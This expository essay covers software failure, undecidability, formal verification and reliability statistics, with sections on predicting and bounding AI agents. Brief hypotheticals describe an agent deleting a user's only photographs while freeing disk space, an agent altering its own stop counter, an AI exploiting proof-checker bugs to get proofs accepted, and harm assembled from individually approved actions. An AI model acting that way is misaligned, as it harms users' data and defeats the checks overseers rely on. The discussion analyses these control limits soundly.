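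In an incident at a large gaming platform, machines kept switching between active and asleep. A program called the cluster manager was meant to keep a minimum number of machines active. After several crashed, the rest were too busy to send the regular signals that showed they were working, so the manager put them to sleep and woke others to replace them. Sleeping took effect at once but waking took longer, so for a while even fewer machines were active. The replacements then had too much work, missed their own signals and were put back to sleep. This cycle continued even after the crashed machines had recovered.

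The case shows that engineers who watch only for slow responses could miss a metastable failure. It is weaker evidence against the overload account, because the loop depended on overloaded machines.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a new cluster manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake, and proved that it always recovers. The proof covers a simplified model, not the platform's own software. A model can also leave out the component that matters. Few designers would have thought to include temperature, but it mattered in another incident the researchers cite. The air conditioning failed, and a thermal manager put an overheating machine to sleep. A load balancer then treated the machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

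### The AT&T failure of January 1990

Farahbakhsh and colleagues' picture of components that upset one another while trying to recover also fits a much older failure. On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States failed for nine hours. Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, reproduces the company's official report, which gives this sequence:

1. At about 2:30 p.m., a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem. It stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, and told the switches connected to it.
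2. When it was ready, it started sending them calls again. Each neighbour took the first call message as a sign that New York was back and began to update its records.
3. Because of a software fault, the processor doing the update was vulnerable for several seconds. If two call messages from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged its data, and it had to reset.
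4. A duplicate processor took over, but another close pair of messages made it reset too, which cut the switch off from the signalling network.

When the neighbour recovered, it sent its own backlog of calls to other switches, which could then fail in the same way. AT&T had loaded the faulty software into all 114 of these switches in mid-December, according to a trade magazine quoted in Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990*. Almost half the calls on AT&T's network failed, according to Burke's *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995), a student paper based on press reports and books.

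Burke attributes the fault to one misplaced `break` statement in a C program. The programmer apparently meant it to exit a small inner block, but it exited the whole section that handled the message, so the program skipped a preparatory step and then overwrote data it needed.

The original trigger lasted only seconds, and the network carried fewer calls than on a normal Monday. The failure continued because each switch's recovery produced messages that could disable another switch. Duplicate processors offered little protection, since they ran the same code and received the same kind of traffic. After their standard procedures failed, engineers stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the processors. They cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m.

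Unlike most of the failures that Huang and colleagues describe, this loop depended on an outright programming error, and AT&T could remove it by correcting the code. Before the failure, the software had passed laboratory tests and run for about a month, including the busy Christmas season. Engineers reproduced the problem in a laboratory once they knew what to look for. A test in which one switch recovered while another sent it closely spaced calls might well have found the fault earlier, although AT&T said that nobody could have predicted the combination of events.

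### What the remedies cost

A retry budget limits retries to a share of normal traffic. With a budget of 10%, the 800 requests a second in the retry-storm example produce at most 880 attempts, so the server always has capacity to catch up. The drawback is that more users see errors during minor faults. If one attempt in five fails at random, allowing three attempts per request without a budget leaves 0.8% of users with an error. With the 10% budget, only half the failed requests get a retry, and 12% of users see an error.

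Retry limits also have to account for every layer of a system. If a request passes through three programs in a row, and each makes up to three attempts to reach the next component, the component after the third program may receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts. A limit that looks modest to each team can therefore leave almost no range of load in which the system is stable.

Load shedding means turning requests away so that the server can answer the rest in time. In the example, an operator who waits until the retry storm has developed must turn away more than 58% of users to get demand below 333. Rejecting requests early is less disruptive. If the queue holds at most 900 attempts, the server answers each one it accepts within 0.9 seconds and soon catches up, though some users get errors until it does. Rejecting requests also takes work. If each rejection takes a tenth as much work as an answer,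 10,000 attempts a second would leave no capacity for answers.

Backoff makes clients wait before they retry, often doubling the wait each time. If the apps in the example waited five seconds before each retry, the server would clear enough of its queue to survive the 1.25-second pause. But users whose requests were retried would wait more than six seconds for an answer, and a two-second pause would still cause a lasting failure. With a fixed number of attempts, backoff delays the retries but doesn't reduce their number. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer putting new requests first because it avoids the added wait.

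Operators can also add capacity automatically when load rises. Huang and colleagues warn that this may be too slow or too expensive, since losing a cache that answers 99% of requests multiplies the database's load by 100. Longer timeouts make a retry storm less likely, but clients then take longer to notice when a request has actually failed.

Engineers who don't recognise the loop may make it stronger. In 2014 a power loss led to an outage of SimpleDB, an AWS database. Its storage servers overloaded a locking service with retries, then stopped retrying and took themselves out of use. Engineers decided afterwards that the servers should keep retrying, because stopping had hindered the recovery. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries can make the overload worse, and about a year later persistent retries sustained a similar failure in DynamoDB. At Spotify, engineers responded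 to a retry storm by adding detailed logging to the code that handles failed requests. In the next incident, the logging made each retry use more resources and added to the overload.

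## What can be proved about a program without running it

Farahbakhsh and colleagues could prove that their redesigned cluster manager always recovers because they analyzed one simplified design. No method can answer such questions for every program, and two theorems state this limit exactly. People who cite these theorems, especially in writing about AI, often claim more than the theorems prove.

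### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can finish with the correct answer for every possible program and input.

The proof starts by supposing that someone has written H. They can then use it to write another program, D, which takes a program's code as input and does the following:

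1. D asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input.
2. If H answers yes, D loops forever. If H answers no, D stops.

Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any program will stop on a given input. We could then use H to build a program D that reads a program's code, checks H's prediction for that program running on its own code, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own code, it loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

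The theorem allows programs unlimited memory. It leaves room for a method that handles many programs correctly and answers "don't know" about the rest.

Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about what programs compute. It concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

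"Prints 7 for at least one input" is such a property. To test whether a program P stops on an input x, we can write a program T that runs P on x, discards anything P prints, and then prints 7. T prints 7 only if P stops, so a checker that could always tell whether a program prints 7 would solve the halting problem. For other such properties, T's last step is to run a program that has the property, or one that lacks it if programs that never give any output already have it.

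Rice's theorem does not cover some questions about programs. Anyone can count the lines in a program, or find out whether it stops within 1,000 steps by running it for that many steps.

### A five-state machine that runs for 47 million steps

Even tiny programs can be hard to judge. A Turing machine is a simplified computer that reads and writes one cell at a time on an unlimited tape. Its current state and the symbol in the cell determine what it does next. This one has five states and uses only the symbols 0 and 1:

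| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

If the machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros, it reaches state E after six steps, reads a 1, and continues. It first reads a 0 in state E at step 47,176,870, and stops. A modern computer can easily simulate the whole run, but nothing in the table indicates that the run will be that long.

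The busy beaver number S(n) is the most steps that any n-state machine of this kind takes before stopping, starting from a tape of zeros and ignoring machines that never stop. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine above in 1989, which showed that S(5) is at least 47,176,870. To show that S(5) is exactly this number, someone had to prove that every five-state machine that runs longer never stops. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do it.

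*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which a contributor known as mxdys released in spring 2024 after two years of work by an online collaboration. There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables, but the collaborators had to check only 181,385,789 machines, because the other tables are duplicates or differ only in instructions that the machine never reaches. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which recognises certain kinds of machine that stop or run forever. The deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, which would take more than 10^35 years at a billion steps a second.

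No program can calculate S(n) for every n. If one could, anyone could solve the halting problem for these machines by running an n-state machine for S(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never stop.

Some six-state machines are still unsolved. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops only if, at some point, more than two-thirds of the numbers so far are odd. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it can't happen. So we can be almost certain what a program will do without a proof. But the estimate treats the sequence as if it were random, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad models of this kind have predicted that machines would stop when they provably never do.

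A set of axioms may also not settle whether one particular program stops. One Turing machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but this cannot be proved from ZF's axioms.

### Why finite memory doesn't help much

Real computers have finite memory, so one could object that these theorems don't apply to them. A computer with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. If a deterministic program runs for more than 2^n steps without further input, the computer must have returned to an earlier state, and the program will repeat the same steps forever. In principle, one can therefore decide whether the program stops.

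The objection is correct, but it has little practical value for programs of ordinary size:

| Bits of memory | Possible states | Time to go through them at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 1.07 seconds |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 100 billion bits.

About twice the memory a program uses is enough to decide whether one run of it will stop, but the check may take far too long. An analyst can run two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other. If the program ever starts to repeat itself, the faster copy will eventually be in the same state as the slower one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the memory needed when they argue, in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, that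 checking a computer takes a much larger computer, which then needs checking by a still larger one.

Concurrent programs pose the same difficulty, because the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of processes (state explosion), even when each process is small. Deciding whether such a system can reach a particular bad state is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) gives a similar result for finite grids of simple cells that update together. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every PSPACE-complete problem, though nobody has proved this. These results describe the worst case, and model checkers often succeed on small models.

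### Computational irreducibility

The question of what a deterministic program will do after a million steps is always decidable, because running it for that many steps gives the answer. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting what it will do takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself goes through.

His examples are mostly cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at once according to a fixed rule. Rule 110 uses a row of cells that contain 0 or 1. A cell with 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour. A cell with 1 changes to 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and otherwise stays the same. Starting from a single 1 in a row of zeros, the first six rows are:

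```
     1
    11
   111
  1101
 11111
110001
```

Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains that the starting row contains the program and its input, and that the cells settle into a repeating pattern if the program stops. Neary and Woods later proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, according to *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009).

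P-completeness is strong evidence against a large shortcut, but it isn't proof. With one processor for each cell, a parallel computer can find the state after t steps in about t rounds. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* defines a real shortcut as a parallel method whose time grows only with a power of log t. If rule 110 had such a shortcut, so would every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists doubt this, but the question is open. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding that predicting rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence.

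The claim that irreducibility is common is a conjecture. In Wolfram Science, the online edition of his book, Wolfram "strongly suspects" that it accounts for most behaviour that looks complex. The same book describes an automaton whose complicated pattern has a shortcut. Its rows are the decimal digits of successive powers of 2, and any row can be calculated directly and quickly. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram posed as an open problem whether finding the nth cell in the centre column of rule 30, another simple automaton, takes at least about n steps of work.

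A system's ability to carry out any computation doesn't prove that it is irreducible either, although Wolfram wrote in 1985 that such a system must be. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) gives examples of automata that can carry out any computation but, if a standard conjecture holds, can't do so efficiently. Such an automaton may be easy to predict for any fixed number of steps.

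A forecaster may not need to know every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler rules that describe the large-scale behaviour of all 256 automata of rule 110's type, and found them for 240. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but if we group its cells in threes and mark a group 1 only when all three cells are 1, the groups follow a much simpler rule, in which a group stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. We can therefore predict, without following the individual cells, when a long block of ones will disappear. They found much less for rule 110. The simplest result was that the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row, which is correct but not very useful for prediction.

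Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed how to arrange mirrors so that the position of a particle bouncing between them represents a Turing machine's tape, and each pass carries out one step. The particle will enter a certain region if and only if the machine stops, so no method can determine in general whether it will, even if we know its exact starting position.

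This differs from sensitive dependence, which makes prediction hard because we don't know the starting value exactly. In the Bernoulli shift, which drops one binary digit at each step, someone who knew every digit of the starting value could find the first digit after t steps by looking up digit t + 1. It also differs from irreducibility, which concerns how much computation it takes to find the state at a given time. We could still find where Moore's particle is after a million passes by simulating them. Moore proved his theorem, whereas Wolfram's general claim is unproved, but the theorem applies to a system that Moore himself calls "somewhat contrived", and it requires positions with unlimited precision.

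### Programs written so that people can prove things about them

The theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but engineers choose which programs to write and don't have to write any like D. For example, a programmer can make a loop subtract 1 from a positive whole number on each pass and stop at zero, and then prove in one sentence that the loop ends.

Design can also determine whether a whole system is predictable. *On the predictability of coupled automata* (Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1991) studies groups of identical automata under a shared control rule. It shows that a group is easy to predict if the rule has a certain symmetry and hard to predict otherwise. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary rule has this symmetry, but a designer can choose a rule that does.

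The two best-known examples of proved software are seL4, the kernel (core) of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for C programs. Their developers used proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. *seL4* reports a proof that the kernel's C code correctly implements an abstract specification. The figures below for seL4 come from Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, and those for CompCert come from AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*.

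| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof shows | the C code follows the kernel's specification | the compiled program does only what the source program allows |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | 100,000 lines |
| Effort | about 25 person-years, including design and programming | 6 person-years |

The seL4 proof originally covered 7,500 lines of C, so each line of code needed about 27 lines of proof.

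Such a proof covers every input and every length of run, which no test can do. If engineers had tried to prove that the Boeing 787's generator control units never shut themselves down, the proof would have failed at the counter overflow, and they could have found the fault without running the units for 248 days.

The guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions are true. The seL4 developers initially assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some assembly code were correct. They later used an automatic tool to verify the compiled kernel for some types of processor, so users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 project still lists possible faults in its assembly code, its start-up code and its handling of the processor's caches. A defective processor like Facebook's core 59 could also make a verified kernel fail. Trustworthy Systems adds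 that users may expect behaviour that nobody has proved.

CompCert's guarantee is also limited to compilation. According to its *Context and motivations*, if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour is one that the source program allows. A fault in the source program therefore remains in the compiled code. The guarantee is still valuable because safety properties proved about the source code also hold for the compiled code, as Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*.

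Tests support CompCert's proof. Researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith, a tool for finding compiler errors. According to a passage that the seL4 project quotes, by early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith found no case of wrong code. According to a March 2026 CompCert announcement, the compiler had been approved for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical flight software could count their use of the compiler as evidence towards certification.

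### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems may reduce the effort that proofs take. Blanchard and colleagues report that AI systems tested on the first 100 lemmas, or intermediate results, of the proof for S(4) proved 58 of them. That figure is from 2025, and newer systems may well do better. The test also covered only short pieces of a proof that people had already planned.

A proof assistant checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so people can rely on an AI system's proof without trusting the system. They still have to read what the proof claims to prove. The busy beaver proof has 27,274 lines, not counting imported proofs, but its main statement and definitions fit in a 121-line file. Experts also checked that the proof wasn't accepted only because of a bug in the proof assistant. This check would matter at least as much for a proof by an AI system trained to get proofs accepted.

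Making proofs easier to produce won't help if nobody can write the specification. It is fairly clear what a compiler should do, but much harder to define exactly what an AI assistant should do for every request.

### Whether anyone can predict a smarter system

If a system can run any program, it follows only that some questions about it have no general solution. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and we can still predict what its calculator will show for 2 + 2. Some writers nonetheless take the theorems to mean that AI systems are unpredictable in general. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes from the halting problem that digital computers can't predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them, which is false for many algorithms, such as the loop that counts down to zero. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues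 that any sufficiently powerful AI system will behave irreducibly and unpredictably, but the ability to run any program doesn't imply this.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a different argument, which doesn't depend on either theorem. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. The argument has three steps:

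1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the system's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any person.

The second step holds only if the prediction comes in time. Someone who needs a year to work out the system's next move can't play in its place. The person might also predict its decisions by running an exact copy with the same inputs on a faster computer. If we count the copy as part of the person's intelligence, people with good enough tools can be as smart as the system, and prediction is possible. If we don't, the person can make the same decisions without being as smart, and the third step fails.

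The third step also holds only if the person matches the system on every decision, or at least on all the hard ones. A weak chess player can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. The argument therefore shows at most that some of the system's decisions will surprise us, but not how many. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still make statistical predictions that are better than chance.

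He also accepts that people can predict an outcome without predicting each action. IBM's developers didn't know which moves their chess computer, Deep Blue, would make, but they knew it would try to win. A player weaker than a strong chess program may correctly predict that it will beat a beginner, even while getting most of the moves wrong. Many sequences of moves lead to a win, so predicting the win takes less knowledge than predicting the sequence.

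Predicting only the outcome works well in chess because the rules limit what the program can do on the way to winning. Yampolskiy points out that most ways of reaching a desirable result are undesirable, usually because of side effects. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to free up space on a disk. They may correctly predict that the disk will have more space afterwards, but not that the agent will delete the only copy of their photographs. They could prevent this without predicting every command by denying the agent permission to delete anything in the photo folder. They would then need to trust only the permission system.

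### AI systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They imagine a judge, a program that decides from an AI system's input and output whether the output is acceptable. A verifier would decide, for any AI system, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. But a system could be built to run the verifier on itself and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicts, just as D does with H, so no verifier can be right about every AI system.

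Developers can still build particular systems with proven properties. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check each output. This is impractical for a language model, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

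Their more practical proposal is a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any the judge rejects with one it approves. Developers then don't have to predict what the model will produce. But the filter is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say defining the judge is the main difficulty.

An AI agent calls its model in a loop, so it may never stop even if each call finishes. Melo and colleagues suggest either adding a counter that forces the agent to stop after a certain number of steps, or giving the agent a goal with a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any possible reward. The counter guarantees that the agent stops, provided the agent can't change it. The penalty works only if the agent pursues the goal its developers wrote down, which is what the verifier was supposed to establish.

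Melo and colleagues also say that if a system is sure to stop, its other properties become decidable, but this is true only if the system's inputs are limited too. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some program P for n steps, and prints 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, but deciding whether it prints 0 for every n means deciding whether P runs forever.

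Even if the inputs are limited, there may be too many cases to check. An agent that stops after 100 steps and can receive any of 1,000 replies at each step has up to 10^300 possible histories. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may be impractical to answer, and suggest keeping systems within a limit such as 2^80. At a billion checks a second, one computer would still take about 38 million years to make 2^80 checks.

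They also acknowledge that a system which always stops may still be misaligned. Forcing an agent to stop can itself do harm, for instance if the agent is halfway through moving a company's records. A judge that examines one action at a time can also miss harm caused by a combination of actions. It might approve copying a customer file into a shared folder, then later approve making that folder public.

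## What a failure-free record can show

When nobody can prove what a program will do, people usually judge it by what it has done so far. A long run without failures is good evidence that the program will keep working for a short period, but weak evidence that it will keep working for a much longer one.

### Why fixed code can have a failure rate

A deterministic program can have a failure probability because nobody knows when the inputs that trigger its faults will arrive. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, turn this into a formula. If each input has a chance p of triggering a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is:

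1 − (1 − p)^(K × t) ≈ 1 − e^(−p × K × t)

Suppose a flight control computer reads ten inputs a second and must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Then p, the chance of failure on each input, can be at most about 2.8 × 10^-15. This assumes that inputs are independent and that p stays the same throughout the flight.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program handles N independent inputs without a failure. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

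(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ N

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three. If N independent trials produce no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 demands (occasions when it has to act) without failing. Its operators can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

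The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. The probability that this particular program is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what we believed about the program before the test.

The rule works for hours as well as inputs if the failure rate is constant:

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Time with one copy running |
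|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row matters because of civil aviation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

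Since nobody can test for 340,000 years, the certification guidelines for airliner software set no numerical limit on software errors. They call for good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini consider insufficient. Some engineers have defended the guidelines on the grounds that such testing is impossible, while others want stricter practices but no probabilities. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply that both groups still have to argue that their preferred practices make accidents rare enough, and that this is a claim about probability.

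### Even odds of another run as long

An operator may care less about the failure rate than about how much longer the program will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) address this question for someone who starts with no knowledge of the program. They assume a constant failure rate λ, so the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). They also need a prior, which is how plausible each value of λ was before the test, and they treat all values from zero upwards as equally plausible.

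After T hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each λ by e^(−λT), the chance that a program with that rate would have survived. High rates lose almost all their weight. Averaging over the rest gives:

chance of surviving another t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

A program that has run for T hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving another T hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has a 99.9% chance of surviving the next hour, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. With this prior there is also a 95% chance that λ is below 3/T, so the rule of three does describe the particular program.

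Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is rather unrealistic. It gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as much weight as a rate between zero and one. A more common prior for representing ignorance weights each rate λ by 1/λ, but it gives no usable forecast when the test has produced no failures.

They therefore also consider observers who start with some confidence in the program. Suppose an observer wants to conclude, after a test of 1,000 hours, that the program has an even chance of lasting another million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the thousand hours raised it by only four percentage points.

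### Testing more copies, or testing faster

Testers can run many copies at once. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take, on average, to see a single failure of a system that has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight:

| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought few projects could afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive. This objection is weaker for software on phones or in data centres, where a million copies accumulate 3 billion hours of operation in 125 days.

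Testers can also feed a program its inputs faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli find that this works well for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing take 16 days. But a flight control computer already handles about ten inputs a second, so there is little waiting time to remove.

By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the checking program can be trusted. If the checker accepts a certain wrong answer as correct, no number of extra tests will reveal that failure. Littlewood and Strigini also object when people credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and on the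 evidence its developers can afford to gather.

Fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed in 1993, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and about 70 times once 130 had. The faults that cause most failures tend to show up early, as Adams found at IBM.

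### What design and proof can add

Developers may have reasons for confidence besides the test record. For example, they might have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the majority output for each input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

The weak point is the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so several teams tend to get the same ones wrong.

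A test that shows no shared failures may be weak evidence that software versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no shared failure. Someone who then assumed that the versions fail independently would estimate the shared failure rate at about three in 10 billion hours, more than 300 times too low.

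A development method's track record is also only modest evidence that its next product will be reliable. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and any success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%. Even this holds only if the new project resembles the old ones and we know that the earlier products were reliable enough to count as successes.

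Proof can do more because it supports the belief that a program has no relevant faults. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out that a program with a 90% chance of being fault-free has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. They then combine this kind of belief with a failure-free record.

Suppose engineers initially give a program a 50% chance of being fault-free, and it runs for a year without failing. The forecast for a second year is worst if the possible fault had a 41% chance of staying hidden for a year:

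- The chance of surviving the first year was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.71.
- The chance of surviving both years was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41² = 0.59.
- The chance of surviving the second year, given the first, is 0.59 ÷ 0.71, or about 83%.

A more active fault would probably have caused a failure already, and a less active one would probably not cause one for another year. The result is much better than even odds because the earlier prior gave no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. If the engineers start at 90% instead of 50%, the same calculation gives 97%.

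The argument depends on whether the 50% is justified. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that nobody can be certain that even a well-tested older product was fault-free. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof could not yet give almost complete assurance for any practical problem. The proofs of seL4 and CompCert make that judgement seem out of date, even allowing for the assumptions behind them.

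### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few experts could say how plausible they find every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs from them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the method as using the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit these beliefs.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a safety system fails on no more than 5 in 10,000 demands. The most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief gives a 99% probability to a failure rate of exactly 5 in 10,000 and a 1% probability to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 105 in 10,000, which is 21 times the expert's figure.

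A few successful demands rule out the most extreme possibilities. The table shows the worst-case number of failures per 10,000 demands for this expert, depending on how likely they initially thought it was that the system had no faults:

| Failure-free demands | No belief in fault-freeness | 50% belief | 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 102 | 100 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

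The figure in the first column can never fall below 5, because the worst prior puts no weight on lower values. By the rule of three, a record of 1,000 failure-free demands supports a bound of only 30 in 10,000 by itself. Most of the improvement in the table therefore comes from the expert's beliefs, and the method is only as good as the reasons for those beliefs.

A reliability target may also turn out to be stricter than necessary. The software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the plant's safety then showed that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted the software on that basis, and later testing supported the weaker claim.

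Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that estimating software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in every case.

Bishop and colleagues warn that a worst-case figure for one demand can't be reused to forecast a thousand demands, because a different prior may be the worst case for a thousand. Salako and Muhammad (2025) address this in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* by directly calculating the worst-case probability that the software will operate without failure in the future.

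### When the trials are not alike

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that this assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic. They use conservative Bayesian methods to account for doubt about the assumption.

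If testers run a deterministic program 3,000 times from the same state with the same inputs, they get the same result every time, so they learn no more than they would from a single run.

The rule of three assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failure in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. In software that ages, this rate changes as the program runs. Running more copies adds hours to the record without testing any copy for longer. If a million devices each run for 100 days without a failure and then restart, they accumulate 2.4 billion hours, which would suggest a rate below one failure in 800 million hours. But if the program has a counter like the Boeing 787's, a device that runs for 248 days without a restart will fail. Butler and Finelli note that when the failure probability changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the run,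 which takes even more testing.

After an update, the failure-free record describes an earlier version of the program. A team that releases a new version every week never has more than 168 hours of experience per server with the current one. It can count the older record only if it assumes that the update did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini consider that assumption unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except by running the program for a long time afterwards.

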